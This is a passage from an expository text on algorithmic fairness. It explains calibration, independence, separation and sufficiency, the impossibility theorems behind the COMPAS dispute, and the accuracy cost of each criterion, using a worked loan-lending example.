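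Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved a formal version of this idea in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. They compare a trained score with the best possible score, which may use group membership as well as the features. If E is the trained score's average squared error minus the best score's, then the trained score's average departures from calibration by group and from sufficiency are each at most 4√E. For example, if E is 0.0001, each average departure is at most 4 percentage points.

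For a single group that makes up a fraction q of the population, the limit is 2√(E/q). With the same excess error, the limit is about 4.5 points for a group the size of B and 14 points for a group that makes up 2% of the population. A program can therefore be close to the best possible overall and still be badly calibrated for a small group.

The excess error will be small if the program has enough data, if it can represent complex enough patterns, and if the features reveal group membership well enough. The last condition matters only where membership adds information about the outcome. In the loan example membership adds none, so the scores are calibrated even though credit records don't identify group B. If instead only 60% of B's applicants with strong records repaid, the pooled score for a strong record would be (3,200 + 240) / 4,400, or 78%. This score would be 2 percentage points too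 low for A and 18 too high for B, and more files of the same kind would not correct it.

Real scores show the same failure. COMPAS, an American tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending, doesn't take gender into account. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that among defendants with a COMPAS score of seven, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffended. When they removed race from their diabetes model, a predicted risk of 1.5%, the screening threshold, corresponded to an actual risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

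When features carry enough information, a model can be calibrated without special effort. Barocas and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict income from American census survey data for California, Texas and Florida. Among people the model had not been trained on, the share with the positive outcome at each score was close to the score itself for white, Black and Asian people, and for men and women.

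Liu and colleagues found much the same on the Adult income data with logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. Leaving out gender or race made calibration only slightly worse, probably because the other features partly predict them. The groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped in every tenth of the score range, although groups can differ modestly even when their intervals overlap.

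However, a lender using calibrated scores can still turn away creditworthy people. Every version of group B in the table of reversals is calibrated, including the one in which all 2,000 people score 32% and are denied loans. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could exploit this by scoring applicants only on their neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates whatever their race, the scores are calibrated, but the bank could still use them to reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in areas with many defaults.

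Better training does not remove the difference in error rates either. Liu and colleagues prove that even the best possible score has an average violation of separation at least as large as the noise fraction (noise divided by the total variation in outcomes) times the average distance between each group's base rate and the overall rate. In the loan example, the noise fraction is 0.16 / 0.249 = 0.64 and the average distance is 0.058, so the violation is at least 0.037, which is exactly the value for the lender's scores. This value looks small because it compares each group with the overall average and gives group A most of the weight. The gap is larger when the groups are compared directly, since repayers have an average score of 68% in A and 50% in B.

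For a trained score, the guaranteed minimum is lower by 2√E, so it rises towards the full value as training improves. In the Adult experiments, more training records made the scores more accurate and brought them closer to sufficiency, but the violation of separation did not shrink.

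## Which fairness criteria can hold together

The lender's scores satisfy sufficiency but violate separation. In 2016, the same combination led to a public dispute about COMPAS, the American risk-assessment tool. The news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it had rated Black defendants low-risk only about half as often. Because reoffending is the positive outcome, Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Unlike in lending, a false positive here harms the defendant.

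Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that people rated high-risk reoffended equally often in both groups, which means equal positive predictive values. Other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that both sides had described the tool correctly. The scores were roughly calibrated, and predictive values were about equal at the cut-offs under discussion, but error rates differed across the whole range of cut-offs. Because the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, no realistic tool could have satisfied both sides.

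### Why each pair of criteria conflicts

Let R be the score, G the group and Y the outcome. A decision counts as a score with only two values. The criteria then require the following for every score r and outcome y:

- Independence: P(R = r | G = A) = P(R = r | G = B)
- Separation: P(R = r | Y = y, G = A) = P(R = r | Y = y, G = B)
- Sufficiency: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B)

Barocas and colleagues prove that each pair conflicts when base rates differ. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the conflicts to a single decomposition. A group's selection rate is the average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by its base rate p. Subtracting B's selection rate from A's gives:

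gap in selection rates = p_A × (gap in true positive rates) + (1 − p_A) × (gap in false positive rates) + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For the lender's rule, the terms on the right are 0.150, 0.071 and 0.079, which sum to the 0.30 gap between selection rates of 50% and 20%. The last term is the base-rate gap multiplied by a measure of how well the rule separates repayers from defaulters.

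Independence and separation together require every gap to be zero, which leaves (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0. If base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, so the rule must accept repayers and defaulters equally often. The same argument applies to each value of a score, so only a score unrelated to the outcome can satisfy both criteria.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches this conclusion for decisions and illustrates it with a hypothetical bank. Among the bank's mortgage applicants, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. The bank's classifier selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group. It satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but so would selecting applicants at random. Bargh and colleagues note that many legal frameworks rely on equal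 selection rates, partly because checking them does not require knowing the true outcomes, and recommend comparing base rates first.

Independence and sufficiency can both hold only when the groups have equal base rates. Let f(r) be the share of people with score r whose outcome is positive. Under sufficiency, f is the same in both groups. The average of f(R) over a group's members is the group's base rate, because it combines the positive outcomes at every score. If independence also holds, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so these averages, and therefore the base rates, are equal. When base rates differ, even giving everyone the same score violates sufficiency, and even a perfect score violates independence.

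Separation and sufficiency can be handled with the same averages. Under separation, f(R) has the same average among repayers in both groups, m₁, and the same average among defaulters, m₀. Each base rate then satisfies p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Since f lies between 0 and 1, every repayer must have a score at which everyone repays, and every defaulter must have a score at which nobody repays. The textbook's version of this proof excludes perfect scores by assuming that both outcomes occur at every score in every group. Smola and Smola show that perfect scores are the only exception.

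| Pair of criteria | What can satisfy both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only a score unrelated to the outcome |
| Independence and sufficiency | Nothing |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only a perfect score |

When base rates are equal, giving everybody the same score satisfies all three criteria. More useful scores may satisfy them too, but equal base rates do not guarantee that they will.

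The first conflict also limits attempts to make the data fair before training. Some methods transform people's features so that any classifier built on them will treat the groups alike. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, transformed features that satisfy both independence and separation contain no information about the outcome.

### Chouldechova's identity

The COMPAS dispute was about decisions at a cut-off, for which the conflict takes a simple form. In a group of N people, there are p × TPR × N true positives and (1 − p) × FPR × N false positives. The number of false positives for every true positive is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Combining these facts gives Chouldechova's identity:

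FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group B, the right-hand side is 0.32/0.68 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.5 = 0.059, which matches the false positive rate of 5.9% counted from the lender's files. For group A, it is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which also matches the counted rate.

If two groups have the same predictive value, the ratio of FPR to TPR in each group must be proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. This quantity is 1.04 for the Black defendants and 0.64 for the white defendants. At any cut-off with equal predictive values, the ratio of FPR to TPR is therefore about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Critics argued that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, and suggested 7 instead. Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed substantially at 7.

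The lender cannot avoid the trade-off either. If it accepted 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group B, as it does in group A, only 65% of its borrowers in B would repay, compared with 80% in A. To match both A's predictive value and its false positive rate, the lender would have to accept 170% of B's repayers, which is impossible.

Equal predictive values are only half of what sufficiency requires for a decision, which allows another exception. Smola and Smola point out that a rule with no false positives has a predictive value of 100% in every group. For example, the lender might find a feature that identifies half of the repayers in each group with certainty and accept only those people. Both groups would then have the same error rates and predictive values. But 33% of the rejected applicants in A and 19% in B would have repaid, so full sufficiency would still fail.

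Chouldechova also works out how unequal error rates would affect criminal sentences. Suppose a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk rating the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the gap is 20 percentage points and the maximum is one year longer than the minimum, the averages differ by about ten weeks.

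### What Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that estimate probabilities. They considered these conditions:

- Calibration within groups: another name for calibration by group.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
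- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can satisfy all three only if the features determine every outcome with certainty or the two groups have equal base rates. The balance conditions are weaker than separation because they require equal average scores rather than equal distributions, so the theorem rules out more than the corresponding result for separation. The lender's scores are calibrated but fail both balance conditions, since both repayers and defaulters have lower average scores in B than in A.

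The theorem holds even with ample data and a good method. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the exact share of positive outcomes is known for every combination of features. They allow a scoring rule to give people with identical features different scores at random, and the features may reveal a person's group. The result also applies to probability estimates made by human judges. A second theorem shows that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal.

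Relaxing calibration does not necessarily make balance in both classes possible. Smola and Smola also recover a 2024 theorem by Rush Stewart and colleagues, which requires only that each group's average score differ from its base rate by the same amount, such as 5 percentage points too high in both groups. Even under this weaker condition, balance in both classes is impossible without a perfect score when base rates differ.

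### An unfairness budget

A lender that can't meet every criterion may still want to know how large the violations have to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact answer for scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that a score is numerically right for the two groups combined but may be wrong for each of them. For an outcome with two values:

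weighted imbalance among positives + weighted imbalance among negatives + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × (B's share of positives − B's share of negatives)

Imbalance is B's average score minus A's among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is B's rate of positive outcomes minus A's among people with the same score. The weight on each difference is the share of the population with that outcome or score multiplied by b(1 − b), where b is the fraction of those people who belong to B. A difference therefore counts most when many people have that outcome or score and both groups are well represented among them. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

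The lender's scores have a mean squared error of 0.16. Group B makes up 13.8% of the repayers and 25.4% of the defaulters, so the budget is 0.16 × (0.138 − 0.254) = −0.0185. Because the budget is negative, the differences disadvantage B on balance.

| | B minus A | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of repayers | 0.50 − 0.68 = −0.18 | 0.055 | −0.0099 |
| Average score of defaulters | 0.235 − 0.32 = −0.085 | 0.101 | −0.0086 |
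| Repayment rate at a given score | 0 | 0.036 (strong record), 0.114 (weak record) | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.0185 |

The proof uses covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. Membership of B has a covariance of −0.0288 with repayment and, because the scores are calibrated by group, the same covariance with the score. Repayers score 36 percentage points higher than defaulters on average, so B's lower repayment rate accounts for 36% of the covariance with the score. The other 64%, or −0.0185, comes from differences in scores between the groups among people with the same outcome.

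If the lender instead scored every applicant at the overall base rate of 46.4%, both kinds of imbalance would disappear, but the mean squared error would rise to 0.249. The budget would grow to −0.0288 and consist entirely of miscalibration. An intervention that leaves the squared error unchanged can only shift unfairness from one form to another. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because a more accurate score has a smaller budget.

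That conclusion is about a net total, in which differences in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that two groups both have a base rate of 50%. Members of the first score 80% or 20%, as in group A, and everyone in the second scores 50%. The budget is zero because the base rates are equal, but repayers in the second group score 18 points lower on average than those in the first, and defaulters score 18 points higher. Gathering more information about only one group can create such differences while improving overall accuracy.

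Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, the Adult income data, and two datasets from banks. They trained four standard types of model, starting with one feature and adding more until all were included, and adjusted the scores to be calibrated overall. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness shrank almost exactly as predicted. Since the identity is a mathematical fact, the result mainly shows that it can be estimated well from samples of ordinary size.

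In their second experiment, which is more relevant to practice, they applied methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget. The researchers then trained a model with a growing penalty on imbalance, which reduced imbalance but increased both miscalibration and the total. When they penalised imbalance only among people with a positive outcome, imbalance among the others also fell on some datasets, but on COMPAS it changed direction.

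### Why no finite checklist certifies fairness

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of tests can establish that a classifier is fair, even when base rates are equal. In their framework, a typical criterion requires the average of some function of people's features to be the same in both groups. For equal selection rates, the function is 1 for people the classifier accepts and 0 for everyone else.

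Smola and Smola argue, without relying on base rates, that if two groups differ at all, some fairness criterion is violated, however many others are satisfied. They represent each criterion as a direction in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and the difference between the groups as an arrow in that space. A criterion is satisfied when its direction is at right angles to the arrow, so a criterion that points along the arrow is violated. Similarly, a line that does not extend east or north can still extend upward.

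"Unfairness" has a very broad meaning here. Suppose groups A and B had identical base rates, scores and error rates, but B's applicants were younger on average. This would violate a criterion requiring equal average ages. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether such a difference matters depends on the application. The theorem limits what passing a checklist of fairness criteria can prove about a classifier, but it does not imply that every classifier mistreats someone.

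The theorem also assumes that the data can take infinitely many values. The lender's data has only one feature, with two possible values, so a single criterion, equal shares of strong credit records, would be enough to show that the feature has the same distribution in each group.

Smola and Smola used Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data to measure how much of the difference between groups a list of criteria can miss. They used the mathematically best general-purpose criteria, which follow the directions in which the data vary most. They needed 12 of these on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on the Californian data to detect 90% of the squared difference. They also tried a more familiar checklist, matching the groups so that every input feature had the same average in both, but a statistical test could still distinguish the groups on all three datasets.

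Scores satisfy independence if groups have equal selection rates at every possible threshold, and separation if groups have equal error rates at every threshold. When base rates differ, only a score that carries no information about the outcome can satisfy both.

### Outcomes with more than two values

Some of the conflicts arise only when the outcome has two values. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett construct an eight-valued outcome for which separation and sufficiency hold exactly, even though the groups differ and the score is imperfect. Their example can be described as a loan repaid in three instalments. Borrowers in group A pay each instalment on time with probability 1/2, and those in group B with probability 1/4. The outcome is the exact pattern of on-time and missed payment dates, and the score is the number of instalments paid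 on time.

Everyone with the same payment pattern has the same score, so separation holds. Among borrowers who pay two instalments on time, the late one is equally likely to be the first, second or third in both groups. The other scores have the same kind of symmetry, so sufficiency holds too. The score is imperfect because it does not show which instalment will be late. However, it must predict the number of on-time payments without error, and the remaining uncertainty must be unrelated to group. Few real scores are likely to come close to meeting these conditions.

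Elzayn and Goldin give an example with a continuous outcome, the share of a loan that a borrower repays, which is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The lender knows only whether the share will be above 50%, so it predicts 25% or 75%. One group makes up 10% of the borrowers in the lower half and 90% of those in the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the share repaid. The predictions are calibrated within groups and balanced at every outcome. If the lender instead defined success as repaying more than 75%, the outcome would again have only two values, and calibration and balance would conflict.

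They also prove that the conflict persists for continuous outcomes under two conditions. A group's share of the population must only rise, or only fall, as the outcome increases, and average predictions must vary no more than the outcomes. The example breaks the second condition because predictions jump from 25% to 75% as the outcome passes 50%. Without these conditions, a more accurate score can have a larger unfairness budget.

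Independence and separation can also hold together when there are three outcomes. If a lender accepts none of the people who would default, half of those who would pay late and all of those who would pay on time, it would accept 50% of both a group in which everyone pays late and a group divided equally between defaulters and people who pay on time. Independence and sufficiency, however, are incompatible for any kind of outcome that is distributed differently in the two groups.

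### Criteria applied at different stages

The impossibility proofs apply calibration and equal error rates to the same score or the same decision. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, ask whether one organisation could supply a score calibrated by group and another could use it to make decisions with equal error rates. The second organisation would have no reason to consider group membership, because a given score would correspond to the same probability of a positive outcome in both groups.

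The loan example shows that this can work. A credit bureau could combine some applicants with strong and weak records and give them a shared score:

| Group | Applicants | Score | Decision at a threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,703 with strong records, chosen at random | 80% | Accept |
| A | The other 1,297 with strong records and all 4,000 with weak ones | 35% | Reject |
| B | All 400 with strong records and 130 with weak ones, chosen at random | 65% | Accept |
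| B | The other 1,470 with weak records | 20% | Reject |

Within each group, each score equals the actual repayment rate of the people who receive it, so the scores are calibrated by group. A lender that applies one threshold to everyone accepts 54% of repayers and 13.5% of defaulters in both groups. These decisions satisfy separation but not sufficiency, because 80% of the borrowers in A repay and 65% of those in B, so accepted borrowers also repay at different rates. The scores satisfy only sufficiency. Since neither the scores nor the decisions satisfy both criteria, the example is consistent with the impossibility theorems.

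The arrangement works only if the bureau uses group membership and the lender doesn't see the credit records. A lender that saw the records would know that 1,297 people in A with a score of 35% actually have an 80% chance of repaying. The bureau achieves equal error rates by withholding information, and the lender makes about 2,860 errors instead of 2,000.

### Small tolerances

Regulators and companies rarely require two rates to be exactly equal. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that when the requirements are slightly looser, a large set of models can satisfy criteria that are incompatible under exact equality. The paper concludes that meeting several fairness criteria at once is much more achievable than researchers had believed. According to Elzayn and Goldin's summary of the findings, it also tends to become easier as models improve.

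Chouldechova's identity shows that when two groups have the same error rates, the difference between their predictive values depends on both the base-rate gap and the quality of the model. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, and 50% of group A are repayers. If group B's base rate is 45%, the predictive values are 80% for A and 77% for B, within a tolerance of 5 percentage points. If B's base rate is 32%, the predictive values are 80% and 65%. With that larger gap, a better model that accepts 95% of repayers and 5% of defaulters would raise the predictive values to 95% and 90%.

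Calibrated scores can be harder to reconcile with balance. Suppose that, among people with the same outcome, average scores may differ between groups by at most t. Results by Smola and Smola imply that repayers in each group must then score at least 1 − t/|p_A − p_B| higher than defaulters on average. With a tolerance of 5 points and the lender's base-rate gap of 18 points, this minimum is 72 points. Repayers currently score 36 points higher than defaulters in A and 26 points higher in B, so the lender would need far more informative features. If the base rates were only 5 points apart, the formula would set no minimum.

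The same tolerance relaxes the conflict between independence and separation much more. Smola and Smola prove that the difference between a group's true and false positive rates is at most the sum of the selection-rate gap and the larger error-rate gap, divided by the base-rate gap. If the lender allows 5 points for each gap in the sum, the 18-point base-rate gap gives a limit of 10/18, or 56 points. Its present rule achieves 60 points in A and 44 in B. For the Californian income data, where base rates differ by 8.6 points, the limit is above 100 points, so it rules nothing out. The features may not be informative enough to reach these limits.

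Benger and Ligett describe the trade-off between separation and sufficiency as a curve. If the features already contain everything that group membership reveals about the outcome, the curve is convex, so a small departure from full sufficiency can bring a relatively large improvement in separation. If the features leave out some of that information, full sufficiency may be impossible. It is always impossible when the features contain less information about group membership than the outcome does, as they would for a lender that knew nothing about its applicants. Benger and Ligett average departures over the whole population, so a small group can be treated very differently without changing the average much.

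## What it takes to impose each criterion

The lender cannot satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency together, but it can choose one and enforce it. Its single threshold produces the fewest errors possible with its data, so enforcing a criterion that the threshold violates will reduce accuracy. The criteria differ in how much accuracy is lost and in who bears the loss.

### Group thresholds and lotteries

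The simplest method, called post-processing, leaves the score alone and changes only the decisions. Each threshold gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold produces the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal processing). The lender has only two scores, so each group has three points:

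| Who gets a loan | Group A: false positive rate, true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Applicants with strong records | 20%, 80% | 5.9%, 50% |
| Everybody | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

With a common threshold, the groups' rates match only if the lender accepts nobody or everybody. More scores would not necessarily help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which the groups' error rates differ across the whole range of common thresholds. The lender therefore needs a different rule for each group.

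The lender also needs lotteries, because the three points have large gaps between them. If it accepted all of B's strong records and a random quarter of the weak ones, it would accept 62.5% of B's repayers and 29% of its defaulters. This point lies a quarter of the way along the straight line from B's second point to its third. Lotteries turn the three points into a continuous curve. By deciding more cases at random, the lender can also reach points below the curve, but it cannot get above it without better information.

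Equal selection and equal opportunity each require one rate to be equal across groups, so the lender can satisfy either by moving along the groups' curves. Separation requires both the true positive and false positive rates to be equal, so the groups must share a point on or below both curves. The lender can't use either group's current point for both groups. At A's false positive rate of 20%, it could accept at most 57.5% of B's repayers, compared with 80% of A's. At B's false positive rate of 5.9%, it could accept at most 23.5% of A's repayers, compared with 50% of B's.

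Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this use of group thresholds and lotteries in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They prove that if the scores are the best possible ones, no other rule based on the same features and group membership can satisfy separation with a lower expected loss. Barocas and colleagues add that some standard models produce scores close to the best possible when a dataset has many more rows than columns. Post-processing also works on a purchased model that the lender can't retrain, but the lender must know each applicant's group and use it openly.

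Sometimes one curve lies entirely above the other. Suppose the lender had the better information about B described earlier, with 600 applicants scoring 95% and 1,400 scoring 5%. It could then accept 89% of B's repayers and 2% of its defaulters, but it could not match those rates in A. To satisfy separation, it would have to accept 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in B, as it does in A. It could do this by using the score for 69% of B's applicants and deciding the rest by lottery, but B's error rate would rise from 5% to 20%.

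### Who gains and who loses

The table shows the cheapest way for the lender to satisfy each criterion when both kinds of error cost the same. In every case, the lender accepts all of B's strong records and none of A's weak ones.

| | One threshold | Equal selection | Equal opportunity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's strong records accepted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67.6% |
| B's weak records accepted | 0% | 37.5% | 60% | 8.1% |
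| Selection rate, A and B | 50%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 68% | 33.8%, 26.5% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80%, 50% | 80%, 69% | 80%, 80% | 54.1%, 54.1% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 20%, 5.9% | 20%, 41% | 20%, 62% | 13.5%, 13.5% |
| Error rate, A and B | 20%, 20% | 20%, 38% | 20%, 49% | 29.7%, 23.9% |
| Total error | 20.0% | 23.6% | 25.8% | 28.6% |

Under equal selection, another 600 people in B get loans, of whom 120 repay and 480 default. Nothing changes for group A, and the lender bears the financial loss. Equal opportunity adds 960 loans in B, of which 192 are repaid. B then has a higher selection rate than A despite its lower base rate, because reaching more of B's repayers means accepting many applicants with weak records, four-fifths of whom default.

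Separation equalizes the two groups' error rates mainly by treating group A's repayers worse. The curves cross at the rates that the credit bureau's scores produced earlier, 54.1% for repayers and 13.5% for defaulters. The lender turns away 1,297 people in A with strong records, about 1,038 of whom would have repaid. It also lends to 130 more people in B, but only 26 of them repay.

This order of costs depends on how well the credit record predicts outcomes and on the relative cost of the two kinds of error. If the record predicted every outcome correctly, separation and equal opportunity would cost the lender nothing, while equal selection would still force it to make errors. If a default cost three times what a repaid loan earns, the lender would keep 66% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 45% under equal selection. The cheapest way to equalise selection would then be to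 reject 2,400 people in A with strong records and lend to no additional people in B.

This lender's original rule already satisfies sufficiency, so it needs no change. When scores take many values, a common threshold can leave the groups with unequal predictive values, so a lender may have to change its rule to satisfy sufficiency. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies the most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency, as well as decisions that satisfy sufficiency while staying as close as possible to separation. In practice, the second kind was often about as accurate as the first.

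### How much accuracy each criterion must cost

Some of these losses occur with any method. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if two groups have equal selection rates, their error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

To see why, take a group with base rate p and selection rate q. Every false positive adds one person to the number accepted, and every false negative removes one. The difference q − p therefore equals the false positives minus the false negatives, both counted as shares of the group. The error rate is the sum of those shares, so it cannot be smaller than the distance between q and p. With the same q in both groups:

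error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − q| + |q − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|

If the lender selects the same share of each group, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 18 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 9% or more. The actual sum is 58 points because the bound doesn't account for noise. With perfect information, the lender could reach the bound exactly by selecting 50% of each group, making no errors in A and accepting 360 defaulters in B.

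Those 360 errors are 18% of group B but only 3.6% of all applicants. The bound weights both groups equally whatever their size, and Zhao and Gordon note that the total error can be small even when the error for a minority group is large. A lender that wants to minimise total error has a reason to place the unavoidable errors in the smaller group.

The bound loosens if selection rates only need to be close. By the same argument, allowing a 5-point difference would lower the minimum sum from 18 points to 13.

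For separation, Smola and Smola give a bound on the total error. Under separation, their decomposition of the gap in selection rates leaves only the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. If p now stands for the overall base rate, the total error is p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR. Replacing both weights with the smaller of p and 1 − p can only reduce this sum, which gives:

total error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection gap / base-rate gap)

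In the loan example, the selection gap under separation is 7.3 points and the smaller weight is 0.464. The bound on total error is 0.464 × (1 − 7.3/18), or 27.6%, close to the actual 28.6%. To satisfy separation with a total error of only 20%, the lender would need a selection gap of at least 10 points, which would require better features. A perfect predictor would have a gap of 18 points and a bound of zero.

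Giving two groups the same error rate among repayers and the same error rate among defaulters does not make their overall accuracy equal. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) calls the remaining difference the base-rate floor. It equals the base-rate gap times the absolute difference between TPR + FPR and 1. For the lender, this is 18 × 0.324, or 5.8 points, the gap between group A's overall error rate of 29.7% and the other group's 23.9%. Group A's rate is higher because repayers make up a larger share of the group, and the rule rejects 46% of repayers but accepts only 13.5% of defaulters.

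### A test on credit scores from 2003

The best-known comparison of these criteria uses American credit scores from 2003, published by the Federal Reserve. The version in Barocas and colleagues' textbook covers 174,047 people: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. The negative outcome is a serious credit problem, such as being at least 90 days late on one or more accounts. In this example, a false positive costs six times as much as a true positive earns.

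The textbook compares four strategies for setting thresholds. The first maximises profit and can use a different threshold for each group, the second applies a single threshold to everyone, and the other two maximise profit subject to independence or separation. Under maximum profit, the true positive rate is twice as high for Asian people as for Black people. Under independence, the false positive rate is more than three times as high for Black people as for Asian people. Separation removes this gap. The groups' ROC curves look similar, but the score is noticeably more informative for white people than for Black people.

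Barocas and colleagues do not report profits, because their cost ratio is arbitrary and they could not retrain the score to suit each criterion. The original study by Hardt and colleagues, which describes a larger sample of 301,536 scores, does report them. It sets the break-even point at an 82% chance of no default, so a false positive (a loan that defaults) costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away a customer who would have repaid. The loan example below assumes that the two errors cost the same.

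| Strategy | Share of maximum profit, credit scores from 2003 | Share of maximum profit, loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 99.3% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 78.2% |
| Separation | 80.2% | 67.6% |
| Equal selection | 69.8% | 86.4% |

Equal selection is the most expensive criterion for the credit scores and the least expensive for the invented lender. Equal opportunity costs less than separation in both cases because it imposes only part of what separation requires. The difference is large in the credit data because separation prevents the lender from using its better information about white applicants, and the lender must classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict.

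The single threshold reduces profit very little, but it makes Black people who would not default much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal selection reverses this difference. The figures are more than twenty years old and come from one score and an assumed cost ratio, so they show how the criteria can behave on real data rather than what imposing them would cost a lender today.

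### Loans that harm the borrower

Being accepted for a loan can harm an applicant. A borrower who defaults may lose savings and will find it harder to borrow again, so a policy meant to help a group can leave that group worse off.

Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. Borrowers with strong records then gain 20 points on average and those with weak records lose 70. Averaged over all 2,000 members of group B, including those without loans, the change is:

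- One threshold: a gain of 4 points
- Equal selection: a loss of 17 points
- Equal opportunity: a loss of 30 points
- Separation: a loss of about half a point

The harm can also reach people who never borrowed. Barocas and colleagues warn that careless selection from one group gives that group a "negative track record". Under equal selection, 44% of B's borrowers repay, compared with 80% of A's. A later lender that saw only these rates might conclude that B's applicants are bad risks, even though those with strong records repay as often as before.

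More lending can also help a group. With these invented numbers, a loan raises a borrower's expected score whenever the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. At the textbook's cost ratio, a lender requires an 86% chance. Applicants whose chances fall between those figures would benefit on average from loans that the lender refuses, so lowering B's threshold to 70%, for example, would help the group. More lending does harm in the loan example because the only additional applicants available have a 20% chance of repaying.

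The definition of default also matters. In the 2003 data, people default if they fall behind on any account. Hardt and colleagues note that at the common cut-off for the best loan rates, 18% of people defaulted in this sense, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%. Most false positives in their study would therefore have repaid the new loan.

Hardt and colleagues also defend equal opportunity for the incentives it creates. When a lender predicts poorly for a small group, a profit-maximising rule tends to reject the group's good applicants, who can do nothing about it. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions reduce the lender's profit, and the lender can recover some of it by improving its predictions. This is a reasonable argument about who should bear the burden of poor predictions, but it is little help to people who default before the predictions improve, and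 the study does not test whether lenders would respond as intended.

A lender could instead improve its information first. Reich (2021) proves in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* that a group with a lower base rate can match the other group's true positive rate in only two ways. Either the group makes up a larger share of the people accepted than of the people who repay, or the lender's decisions about it are more accurate than those about the other group, with a higher share of repayers among those accepted and a higher share of defaulters among those rejected. She calls collecting more data about the disadvantaged group "affirmative information".

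The loan example shows both ways. Group B makes up 13.8% of the repayers and receives 25.4% of the loans under equal opportunity. With the better information described earlier, it would receive 13.0% of the loans, yet 89% of its repayers would be accepted and 30 of its 600 borrowers would default. Reich compared the strategies in a credit lending exercise. When admission standards were high, more data about the disadvantaged group raised its creditworthy members' chances of getting a loan and could increase the lender's return. This requires informative data at a reasonable price, and collecting the data can intrude on applicants' privacy.

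### The four-fifths guideline and American law

American employers have long used a looser version of independence. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then show that its procedure is related to the job, so a low ratio alone is not conclusive.

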